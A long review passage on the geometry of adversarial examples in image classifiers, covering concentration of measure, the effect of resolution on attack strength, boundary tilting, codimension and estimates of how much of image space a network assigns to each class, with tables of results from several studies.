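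Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because the word here means nearly the opposite of concentration of measure. Data spread evenly over a sphere show strong concentration of measure, but no tiny set contains most of the data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer word "localized".

Localization is a weak requirement in high dimensions. At d = 3,072, the smallest ball containing the image cube has a radius of 27.7, and the cube fills about one part in 10^966 of it. If a classifier gives a class a sizeable part of that ball and resists changes of 8/255 in every coordinate, the theorem requires the class to fit into roughly one part in 10^86 of the ball. A class spread evenly over the whole cube meets this requirement but is still vulnerable, by the cube theorem.

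A robust classifier also needs the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a set containing all but a share δ of its members, and at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Pal and colleagues proved that some classifier then fails on at most a share δ + γ of images under attack. This classifier gives a class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, except points also within ε of another class's set. The guarantee comes from the separation between the sets and doesn't depend on their volumes.

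An example on the unit sphere shows why the sphere theorem gives no guarantee for such data. One class lies within 0.1 of a pole, and its members are equally likely to be at any distance from the pole up to 0.1. This makes the density at the pole infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. If the classifier cuts the sphere at the edge of the first class, a change of 0.01 flips only 10% of that class, in any dimension. If the first class were spread evenly over the same area, nearly all of it would lie within 0.01 of the edge at d = 3,072.

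Pal and colleagues argue that photographs are probably separated, because a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to produce a picture of a cat. This argument relies on human judgement rather than measurement. They also calculated distances between the CIFAR-10 test images, but the resulting guarantee covers only those images.

For handwritten digits, Pal and colleagues built a classifier that uses the structure of the data, on the assumption that each class lies near a flat surface of low dimension. It reconstructs an input from a few of 10,000 stored training images and returns the most common label among those few. The answer provably stays the same throughout a region with flat faces, which extends much farther in some directions than in others. About 97% of its answers were right. Its guarantee covered some changes that fooled a classifier protected by randomized smoothing,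 though smoothing can guarantee the answer against larger changes in other directions.

### Measuring concentration in small pictures

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how far concentration of measure limits an imperfect classifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They searched for the error region that holds a given share of the images but has as few other images as possible within reach of an attack. For attacks with an L-infinity limit, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that the estimate from the best such region approaches the true limit as the numbers of boxes and images grow together.

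The table compares the regions they found with robust networks of the time that had similar error rates on unaltered images.

| Data and limit | Error region, no attack | Error region, under attack | Robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.4% | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 14.2% | 29.2% | 53.0% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration can account for at most about 29 of the network's 53 failures per hundred images, and a better search could only lower the 29. On MNIST, the gap between the failures concentration can account for and the network's actual failures was small under the L-infinity limit but large under the L2 limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason networks fail. However, they showed only that a suitable error region exists, and it may be impossible to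 train a classifier that makes its mistakes exactly there.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same method found a region that would allow a classifier with about 6% ordinary errors to reach a robust accuracy of 82%. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) raised this to above 93% by searching among half spaces, each of which is everything on one side of a flat surface. Prescott and colleagues also proved that, for normally distributed data with equal variance in every direction, the best half space under an L-infinity limit depends on a single coordinate. This is the same effect that protected the one-coordinate classifier in the cube. Their results suggest that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability in the image sets they tested.

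But these concentration estimates do not depend on the labels. Randomly reassigning every label in CIFAR-10 would leave the estimates unchanged, although the classes would become impossible to learn. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two normally distributed clusters, one for each class. The error region that is hardest to reach lies on the side of one cluster farthest from the other. No sensible classifier would make its mistakes there, because those inputs are the easiest to label.

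Zhang and Evans therefore considered only error regions where people disagree about the labels. They used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that several people had labelled, and gave each image a score for disagreement. The score is one minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If 60% say "cat", the official label, and 30% say "dog", the score is 0.7. They required error regions to have an average score about as high as those of leading classifiers, which considerably lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy. They suggest that ambiguous images may explain more of the remaining vulnerability than concentration does. However, because they took the required score from existing classifiers, the new limit applies only to classifiers that make similar mistakes.

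### The volume of a class at higher resolution

MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 28 and 32 pixels wide, so these estimates cannot show what happens as real photographs gain detail. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged digits, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, but both did so by copying pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead started from large pictures and shrank them, so that the bigger versions contain real detail. They used three image sets:

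- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten generators made each one.

They first tested whether the classes are localized. For each class, they found its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. They then took the smallest box that contains every picture in the class and has its edges along these directions, and wrote its volume as exp(-λd). A larger λ means a smaller box, and exp(-λ) is the geometric mean of the box's edge lengths. The table gives averages over the classes, with edge lengths converted into brightness steps.

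| Image set | λ at 32 pixels | λ at 96 pixels | Mean edge at 32 pixels | Mean edge at 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 115 steps | 14 steps |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 112 steps | 26 steps |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 71 steps | 17 steps |

If λ stayed constant, the volume would shrink exponentially with d. It rose, so the volume shrank even faster.

The estimate relies heavily on artificial pictures. With fewer pictures than dimensions, the box is flat in some directions and has no volume. At 96 pixels the dimension d is 27,648, but VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class. The researchers therefore went no higher than 96 pixels and produced at least 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the photographs. Each seed photograph supplied 100 versions and each food photograph 60. They describe the enlarged set as a numerical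 device rather than a faithful sample of the class.

The box also comes out too thin when the number of pictures barely exceeds d. For 30,000 independent draws from a normal distribution, this error raises λ by about 0.4 at 96 pixels and hardly at all at 32. That is a small part of the measured rise, but the error could be much larger here because 100 versions of one photograph are far from independent.

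λ should rise somewhat with resolution, because neighbouring pixels become more alike and images barely vary in many directions. If the extra pixels were exact copies, the volume would be zero. λ also rises for the image set as a whole. At 96 pixels, it was 2.46 for all of ResynthDB together and 2.70 for its average class, so the mean edge of a class's box was about 79% of the mean edge for the full set. The boxes may overlap even if each class is localized. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure separation, which they consider generally intractable for real images.

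### Why the bound then guarantees nothing

A class that fits into a box of volume exp(-λd) has a peak density of at least exp(λd). With that density, the cube theorem guarantees that a share of at least

1 - exp(-d × (π × MSE - λ)) / (2π√(d × MSE))

of the class is vulnerable. When d is large, this is positive only if the MSE exceeds about λ/π. The smallest λ for any class at any resolution was 0.66, which requires an MSE of 0.21. Two random points in the cube have an average MSE of 0.17, so an attacker could replace the whole picture with static and still fall short. The attacks in the same study needed an MSE of less than 0.001. Even if the artificial pictures made λ a hundred times too large, the bound would guarantee nothing for these attacks.

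Since the theorem settles nothing here, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues went on to attack actual networks.

### Attacks from 64 to 400 pixels

They trained separate networks on pictures with 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per edge. Three of the four architectures are convolutional: ResNet-50, a small MobileNet and a small EfficientNet. The fourth puts a small classifier on top of CLIP's fixed image encoder. They tested each architecture in four settings: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two defences that clean the input with JPEG compression or AI-based denoising. Across three image sets, this makes 192 networks.

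The attack was a form of PGD that stops as soon as the label changes. For each network, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recorded the MSE that was enough to flip 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. The table shows this MSE, in millionths, for the most robust network at each resolution.

| Image set | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
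| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 23-fold |

The trend holds across networks, not only for the most robust one. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, attacks needed a smaller MSE at 400 pixels than at 64 for all 32 combinations of architecture and setting. Networks for larger pictures were generally more accurate on unaltered images, so they sometimes still gave more right answers under very weak attacks.

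### Smaller per pixel, larger in total

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network for Food-30 at every resolution, so we can compare resolutions without changing the network. The table converts this network's MSE into the typical change per coordinate (the square root of the MSE) and the L2 distance.

| Pixels per edge | d | Typical change per coordinate | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
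| 64 | 12,288 | 4.5/255 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 3.1/255 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 2.4/255 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 1.9/255 | 5.2 |

As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the change the attack needed per coordinate fell by a factor of 2.4, while the total distance it needed rose by a factor of 2.6. The change per coordinate is the better guide to visibility, because people usually see both versions of a photograph at a similar size.

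The result lies between two simple predictions. If the necessary L2 distance had stayed the same, as the √d growth of gradients in untrained networks implies, the change per coordinate would have fallen from 4.5 steps to 0.7. If the network had ignored the extra detail, the change would have stayed at 4.5 steps.

A classifier can ignore the detail by averaging blocks of pixels first, as with the enlarged digits. The network for 64 pixels would then be as robust on larger photographs as it is on small ones, provided it works equally well on pictures shrunk by averaging. Accuracy would be lower, as it usually is with small pictures. So the loss of robustness on Food-30 comes from how the networks for large pictures use the extra dimensions, and is not an unavoidable result of having them.

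The total distance was larger at 400 pixels than at 64 for all 12 convolutional combinations on Food-30, but smaller for seven of the 12 on ResynthDB. For the adversarially trained MobileNet on ResynthDB, it fell from 0.93 to 0.32, so higher resolution made this network easier to fool by either measure. At 400 pixels, the typical change per coordinate was 0.12 brightness steps, which an 8-bit file cannot record unless the attacker concentrates the change in a few coordinates.

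### The extra cost of a chosen label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved a version of the cube theorem for an attacker who wants one particular label rather than any wrong answer. The region for that label may fill much less than half the cube. If its volume is V, it must first be widened by an extra L2 distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π) to fill half. If 30 labels share the cube equally, this extra distance is about 1.0 at any resolution. For a fixed MSE, the distance needed to force any error grows with √d, so the extra distance becomes negligible by comparison.

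The proof assumes that every label keeps at least a fixed share of the cube and that no class becomes too dense as d grows. The volume estimates contradict the second assumption, but the experiments still gave a similar result. The table shows the factor by which the MSE had to grow for the attacker to choose the label, averaged over the target labels.

| Image set | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
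|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

An MSE 2.6 times as large means a change only 1.6 times as large in each coordinate, so an attacker can usually choose the label without changing the image much more. The hardest target labels needed between 3.0 and 6.5 times the MSE. The MSE ratios shrank on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB they fell and then rose again. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the ResynthDB perturbations are so small that the ratios become sensitive to numerical error.

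The results agree only loosely with the theorem. On Food-30, choosing the label added about 1.7 to the L2 distance at 64 pixels and 3.2 at 400, instead of a constant 1.0. This is another sign that the theorem's assumptions do not hold for these pictures.

### What else changed with resolution

The direction of the trend is much more certain than its size, because the comparison of the most robust networks sometimes mixes architectures. On VegSeed, the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other resolutions. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the MSE fell about sixfold instead of fifteenfold. On ResynthDB, the most robust network was a MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an EfficientNet at 256 and the CLIP model with JPEG compression at 400. Some individual networks there had much steeper falls than this comparison shows, such as one of more than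 300-fold for the adversarially trained MobileNet.

CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so its encoder always receives 150,528 numbers. Yet the MSE needed to fool it also fell as resolution rose, about sixfold on Food-30 with ordinary training, and a larger network input cannot explain this. One possible reason is that an attacker who changes a 64-by-64-pixel picture before the model enlarges it can vary only 12,288 numbers independently. Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker with fewer usable dimensions needs a larger perturbation. Another possible reason is that the larger originals contain more detail.

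Adversarial training may also have been weaker for large pictures. The training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had a fixed L2 length, as is usual in PGD for L2 attacks, the total change could not exceed an L2 distance of 2. Spread evenly over all coordinates, that is 4.6 brightness levels per coordinate at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400. Training equally hard per coordinate would have required an L2 distance that grew in proportion to the picture's edge length. This may account for part of the fall in the adversarially trained networks, but it cannot explain the trend in networks with ordinary training.

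Adding real detail to an image changes the task as well as the dimension. A network for large pictures can use fine textures that shrinking removes, and an attacker may be able to reverse these easily. The steepest falls occurred on ResynthDB, where the networks have to recognise faint traces of the generator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension may matter more when a classifier has to rely on such weak evidence. It is equally possible that the evidence itself is fragile and that higher resolution only provides more of it.

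Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe high input dimension as a fundamental factor in adversarial examples, but they leave open whether the trend comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images, or particular properties of neural networks.

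## How much of image space a network assigns to each class

A classifier gives a label to every point in the cube of possible images, but developers train it on photographs, which occupy only a thin part of the cube. Almost any point picked at random looks like static. Photographs of one kind of thing have an intrinsic dimension of roughly 10 to 45 by the measurements described below, far less than the cube's thousands of dimensions. The training images determine the network's labels on and near this thin part. Farther away, the labels depend on the network's design, its starting weights and how it extrapolates from those images.

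### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, ask why a tiny change can move nearly any photograph into another class, even though a good classifier separates the two classes almost perfectly and they therefore seem far apart. They argue that the decision boundary separates the photographs in the right place but also extends into the image space around them, where it can lie very close to them.

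A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose all the data lie near a horizontal line through the origin, with heights that have a standard deviation of only 0.001. One class is centred 1 unit to the left of the origin and the other 1 unit to the right. A vertical boundary through the origin separates them. The table shows what happens as this boundary tilts towards the horizontal.

| Tilt of the boundary | Distance from a class centre to the boundary | Share of points on the wrong side |
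|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0% |
| 89° | 0.017 | 0% |
| 89.9° | 0.0017 | 4% |

At 89 degrees the classifier is as accurate as before, but an attacker who moves a point up or down needs a step 57 times shorter. Tilting doesn't reduce accuracy until the boundary is about as close to the points as their variation in height. Tanay and Griffin also calculated the effect of tilting for data that spread along the line in a single normal distribution. If the variance along the line is a million times the variance across it, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the points.

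To show that high dimension alone does not cause adversarial examples, Tanay and Griffin made 100-by-100-pixel images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the pixels on the right equally. An attacker can push an image from the black class across the boundary only by turning its right half visibly grey, so this classifier has no adversarial examples even though each image has 10,000 pixels.

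They then replaced 5% of the images with pure static, which can only be classified by guessing. With regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, the boundary tilted by only 3 degrees. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, including the static, and the boundary tilted by 87 degrees. A barely visible perturbation that looked like noise could then flip the classifier's answers.

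Handwritten 3s and 7s gave a more mixed result. Strong regularisation kept the boundary within about 4 degrees of the one midway between the average 3 and the average 7, while weak regularisation let it tilt by 83 degrees. The error rate on new digits was lowest with intermediate regularisation, so some tilt evidently helps. This is because a direction in which digits vary only slightly can still help tell the classes apart, like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

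In an extreme case, Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that they varied equally in all directions. This magnified tiny numerical errors in directions where digits do not vary at all. The resulting classifier got only 1.5% of new digits wrong, but a change of about 10^-18 in L2 distance could flip its answer.

Overfitting can explain only part of why deep networks are vulnerable, although Tanay and Griffin suspected that the cause was the same as for the overfitted linear classifiers. In the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, a new network learned from perturbations to classify photographs it had never seen, which would be impossible if the perturbations exploited only overfitting. Tilting, however, can occur without overfitting, because it requires only a direction in which the data vary little and a training method that does not keep the boundary upright.

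### Directions that lead away from the data

If data in a d-dimensional space vary in k independent ways, d - k perpendicular directions lead away from them. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) calls this number the codimension and argues that it is a key reason adversarial examples are so common. Photographs of CIFAR-10 size have d = 3,072, so if k = 20, the codimension is 3,052.

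A robust classifier must be correct on the data and on every point an attacker can reach from them. Together these points form a tube around the data. The tube has all d dimensions of image space, even if the data have only two. Adversarial training covers the part of the tube within reach of a training image, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved can be a very small fraction of the tube.

If n training points lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet of area A in d-dimensional space, the balls of radius r around those points fill at most a fraction 2πnr²/(dA) of the tube of radius r around the sheet. In one test, 225 training points form a grid on a square sheet with sides of 20, so every point of the sheet is within a distance of 1 of a training point. With r = 1, the balls fill at most 3.5% of the tube at d = 100 and 0.1% at d = 3,072.

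The share shrinks because most of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies near its outer surface, as it does in a high-dimensional ball. A point 0.999 away from the sheet is within 1 of a training point only if the nearest point on the sheet is within 0.045 of that training point. For data with k dimensions, the number of training points needed to cover the tube grows in proportion to d^(k/2). With k = 20, doubling d multiplies the number by about 1,000.

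This limits what adversarial training can guarantee if a network behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. Real networks generalise beyond them, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also ran experiments. They trained networks to tell apart two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, and then added coordinates that were zero for every point. Networks with ordinary training became steadily easier to fool as more coordinates were added. When the circles were replaced with two parallel sheets, adversarial training against changes of up to 1 still left errors at distances below 1, and these errors moved closer to the data as coordinates were added. Using up to 14 times as many training points helped but did not solve the problem.

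The extra coordinates hurt these networks because ordinary training never changes the weights attached to an input that is always zero. Those weights keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the closest training point, has no such weights. It correctly labelled essentially all the attacked points from the circles, but those attacks had targeted the networks. On MNIST, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, with digits that began to look like the target class.

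Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured how directly the perturbations pointed away from the circles. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the same measurement for random directions.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of pointing straight off the circle | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

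The attack points away from the data clearly more than random noise does when there are few extra coordinates. With 500, random noise points away from the data at least as directly as the attack, because almost every direction does. The angle is therefore good evidence about the network only when the codimension, the number of extra coordinates, is small.

### Examples that stay on the data

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) asked whether adversarial examples must fall outside the range of images the data could contain. To know exactly how their images could vary, they took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. They also used handwritten characters, pictures of clothes and photographs of faces, and trained image generators to approximate the variation within each class of these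 images.

For an ordinary adversarial letter, the nearest image found among those the shifts and rotations could produce was almost always the original letter, so the whole perturbation pointed away from the data. As with the circles, this result calls for caution, because in a space of 784 dimensions random noise would also have more than 99% of its length perpendicular to a six-dimensional surface.

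The more informative test restricted the attacker to images that could have come from the data distribution. Stutz and colleagues adjusted the numbers that determine a letter's position and shape, or the inputs of a generator trained on a single class, rather than changing pixels directly, which should leave the correct label unchanged. These attacks also succeeded, though they were significantly harder to find. The resulting changes were meaningful to people, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

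They then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the networks made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images, the attacks restricted to the data succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on the data are test errors found by deliberate search, and that the weakness off the data is a separate problem that more training images do not solve.

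The evidence is strongest for the letters, where the variation is known exactly. For faces, most of the restricted examples looked unrealistic because the generators were not good enough. The experiment also shows that a network can fail even when the attacker stays within the data, so leaving the data cannot be the full explanation. Gilmer and colleagues found the same on their concentric spheres.

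### Collecting everything a network calls a cat

These studies cover only images near the data. Salvatore and colleagues instead tried to measure the whole region that a network assigns to a class, which they define as all images in the cube that the network puts in that class with a probability above 90%. They call this set a perceptual manifold, but "class set" is plainer.

To sample images that a network confidently assigns to a class, researchers start with static, in which every coordinate is a random number between 0 and 1. They compute the gradient of the logarithm of the class's probability, move the image a step in that direction and reset any coordinate that has left the range from 0 to 1. They repeat this until the probability exceeds 90%. This is effectively an adversarial attack that starts from static and has no distance limit. With a standard network, the images produced for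 the class "cat" still look like static.

Salvatore and colleagues estimate the dimension of a class set from up to a million such samples in two ways:

- **The participation ratio** measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. It is the square of the sum of the variances along perpendicular principal directions, divided by the sum of their squares. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has 90% of the variance, it falls to 1.2.
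- **The two-nearest-neighbour estimate** uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a surface with k dimensions, the second is at least twice as far away as the first for a share 2^-k of the samples. That is a quarter of them in two dimensions and about one in a million in 20. The estimate comes out too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with k, so Salvatore and colleagues treat large values as lower bounds.

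| Network | d | Participation ratio, class set | Participation ratio, photographs | Neighbour estimate, class set | Neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
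| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

For CLIP, the class set contains the images whose similarity to a text such as "a photo of a cat" is at least 0.6. For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the required probability to 80%. They also gave CLIP a meaningless string of letters, and the class set had about the same dimension as for real descriptions.

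They attribute adversarial examples to class sets that have almost as many dimensions as the cube and fill so much of the cube that every image is close to every class. They call the mismatch with photographs "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that nobody can solve adversarial examples without removing this mismatch.

### The trend across 18 networks

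If this is right, robust networks should have class sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was still about 250 and the neighbour estimate about 150, well above the figures for photographs. The table lists some of the individual class sets.

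| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio of some class sets | Appearance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | Static |
| 43.21% | Frog 3,016, dog 1,397 | Unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | Dog 307, horse 289 | Both recognisable |
| 71.07% | Horse 140, dog 133, deer 80 | All three recognisable |

A group of ImageNet networks showed the same trend, and samples from the most robust ones contained textures and parts of objects. The distance static had to move also increased. The squared L2 distance was close to zero for standard networks and reached about 600 for class sets with the fewest dimensions, more than the 512 between two random images. Distances were slightly shorter when searches started from photographs, but the networks ranked in much the same order.

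Dimension and robustness are less closely linked than the overall trend suggests. In the network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the frog set has almost as high a participation ratio as the class sets of a network that resists no attacks. Class sets with lower dimension still differ from photographs in other ways. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples vary overlap with those of photographs only slightly more than chance.

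### The ellipsoid calculation

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with distance. They replace the class set with a solid ellipsoid that extends in k of the d dimensions and has its centre at a random point in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

(d - k)/6 + (√(k/6) - R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The second term counts as zero if R is greater than √(k/6).

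The formula follows from the squared distance between two random points, which averages 1/6 per coordinate. In the d - k directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the image must move the whole distance, which contributes (d - k)/6 to the squared distance. In the other k directions, the image is typically √(k/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and the ellipsoid already covers R of that distance.

Salvatore and colleagues report that, for ellipsoids with semi-axes between 6 and 30 at d = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. The 50 probably comes from their simulation, because the formula gives about 11 for the full ellipsoid (R is 19.3 and √(3,072/6) is 22.6).

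The ellipsoid is out of an attacker's reach by either number. The distance to it is the square root of each number, about 7.1 for the simulation and 3.3 for the formula, while the longest change allowed at 8/255 per coordinate is 1.74. Increasing R from 19.3 to 20.9 would close the gap, so whether an attacker can reach the ellipsoid depends on its size as well as its dimension. The ellipsoid is also much too big to be a set of images, because its volume is about 10^275 times that of the whole cube and most of it lies outside.

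The model is less accurate for robust networks. With k = 250, the first term alone gives a squared distance of 470, or a distance of 21.7, which is 12 times the attacker's limit. Attacks within that limit still succeed on many photographs, even against the best network on the leaderboard, but almost none would succeed if 21.7 were the distance from a typical photograph.

### What the dimension estimates measure

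A more basic problem is that the samples start as static, which may account for most of the measured dimension. In a finite sample, even pure static has a participation ratio below d, because chance makes it vary more in some directions than in others. With N samples, the ratio is about 1/(1/d + 1/N). For a million samples, that is 3,063 at d = 3,072 and about 131,000 at d = 150,528, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues found for the standard CIFAR-10 network and the ResNet-50. A rough calculation of the neighbour estimate for static gives about 500 and 3,500, close to their lower bounds for the CIFAR-10 network and CLIP.

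For standard networks, the search evidently barely changed the static before the network reached 90% confidence in its answer. This is mostly the same vulnerability that the dimension is meant to explain. The method also creates part of the trend, because samples that need only a small change keep the dimension of static, while a large change can give them a common structure and lower the ratio. Adversarial training makes networks require larger changes, so robustness, distance and measured dimension would be correlated even if dimension had no causal effect.

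A class set can also have a high dimension but a small volume. No image can have a probability above 90% for two classes at once, so the ten class sets of a CIFAR-10 network don't overlap, and their volumes add up to at most the volume of the cube. One of them could fill far less than a tenth of it. Shortening every axis of the cube by 10%, for example, removes nearly all its volume but leaves the participation ratio at 3,072.

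The 90% threshold is another difficulty. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident. The class set of a robust network therefore leaves out many photographs it classifies correctly. The CLIP threshold is even stricter, since ordinary photographs reach a similarity of only about 0.3 to a description like "an image of a cat". Multiplying all of a network's final scores by the same positive number would change its confidence, and therefore the size of the class set, without changing its answers or its true robust accuracy.

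The figures of 10 to 20 on the human side of the comparison have the opposite problem, because they describe collections of photographs rather than every image that people would accept as a cat. People still see a cat when faint noise is added to a cat photograph in any direction, so the set of images they accept also extends in all d dimensions. The participation ratio barely reflects this because faint noise adds little variance.

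A fairer comparison would start from static for people too, and stop when a person recognises the object. At 224 by 224 pixels, many pictures made of three parts static to one part photograph would probably still be recognisable. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 20 and are typically 130 apart, the ratio for these mixtures is about 4,000, which is 200 times the figure for photographs but still far below 130,000. People and standard networks would still differ, because only the mixtures contain a visible object.

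The sampling also has gaps. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks whose gradients give the search little direction. They sometimes had to change the search method for robust networks, and the search failed completely for one class in each of two networks. Gradient ascent also finds the images easiest to reach from static, which may not be typical of the class set.

The comparison of 18 networks shows a correlation, and none of the networks had been trained specifically to have smaller class sets. A direct test would reduce the dimension of these sets without using adversarial examples and then measure robust accuracy. The preprint dates from March 2026, and no other group seems to have published such a test or a detailed reply.
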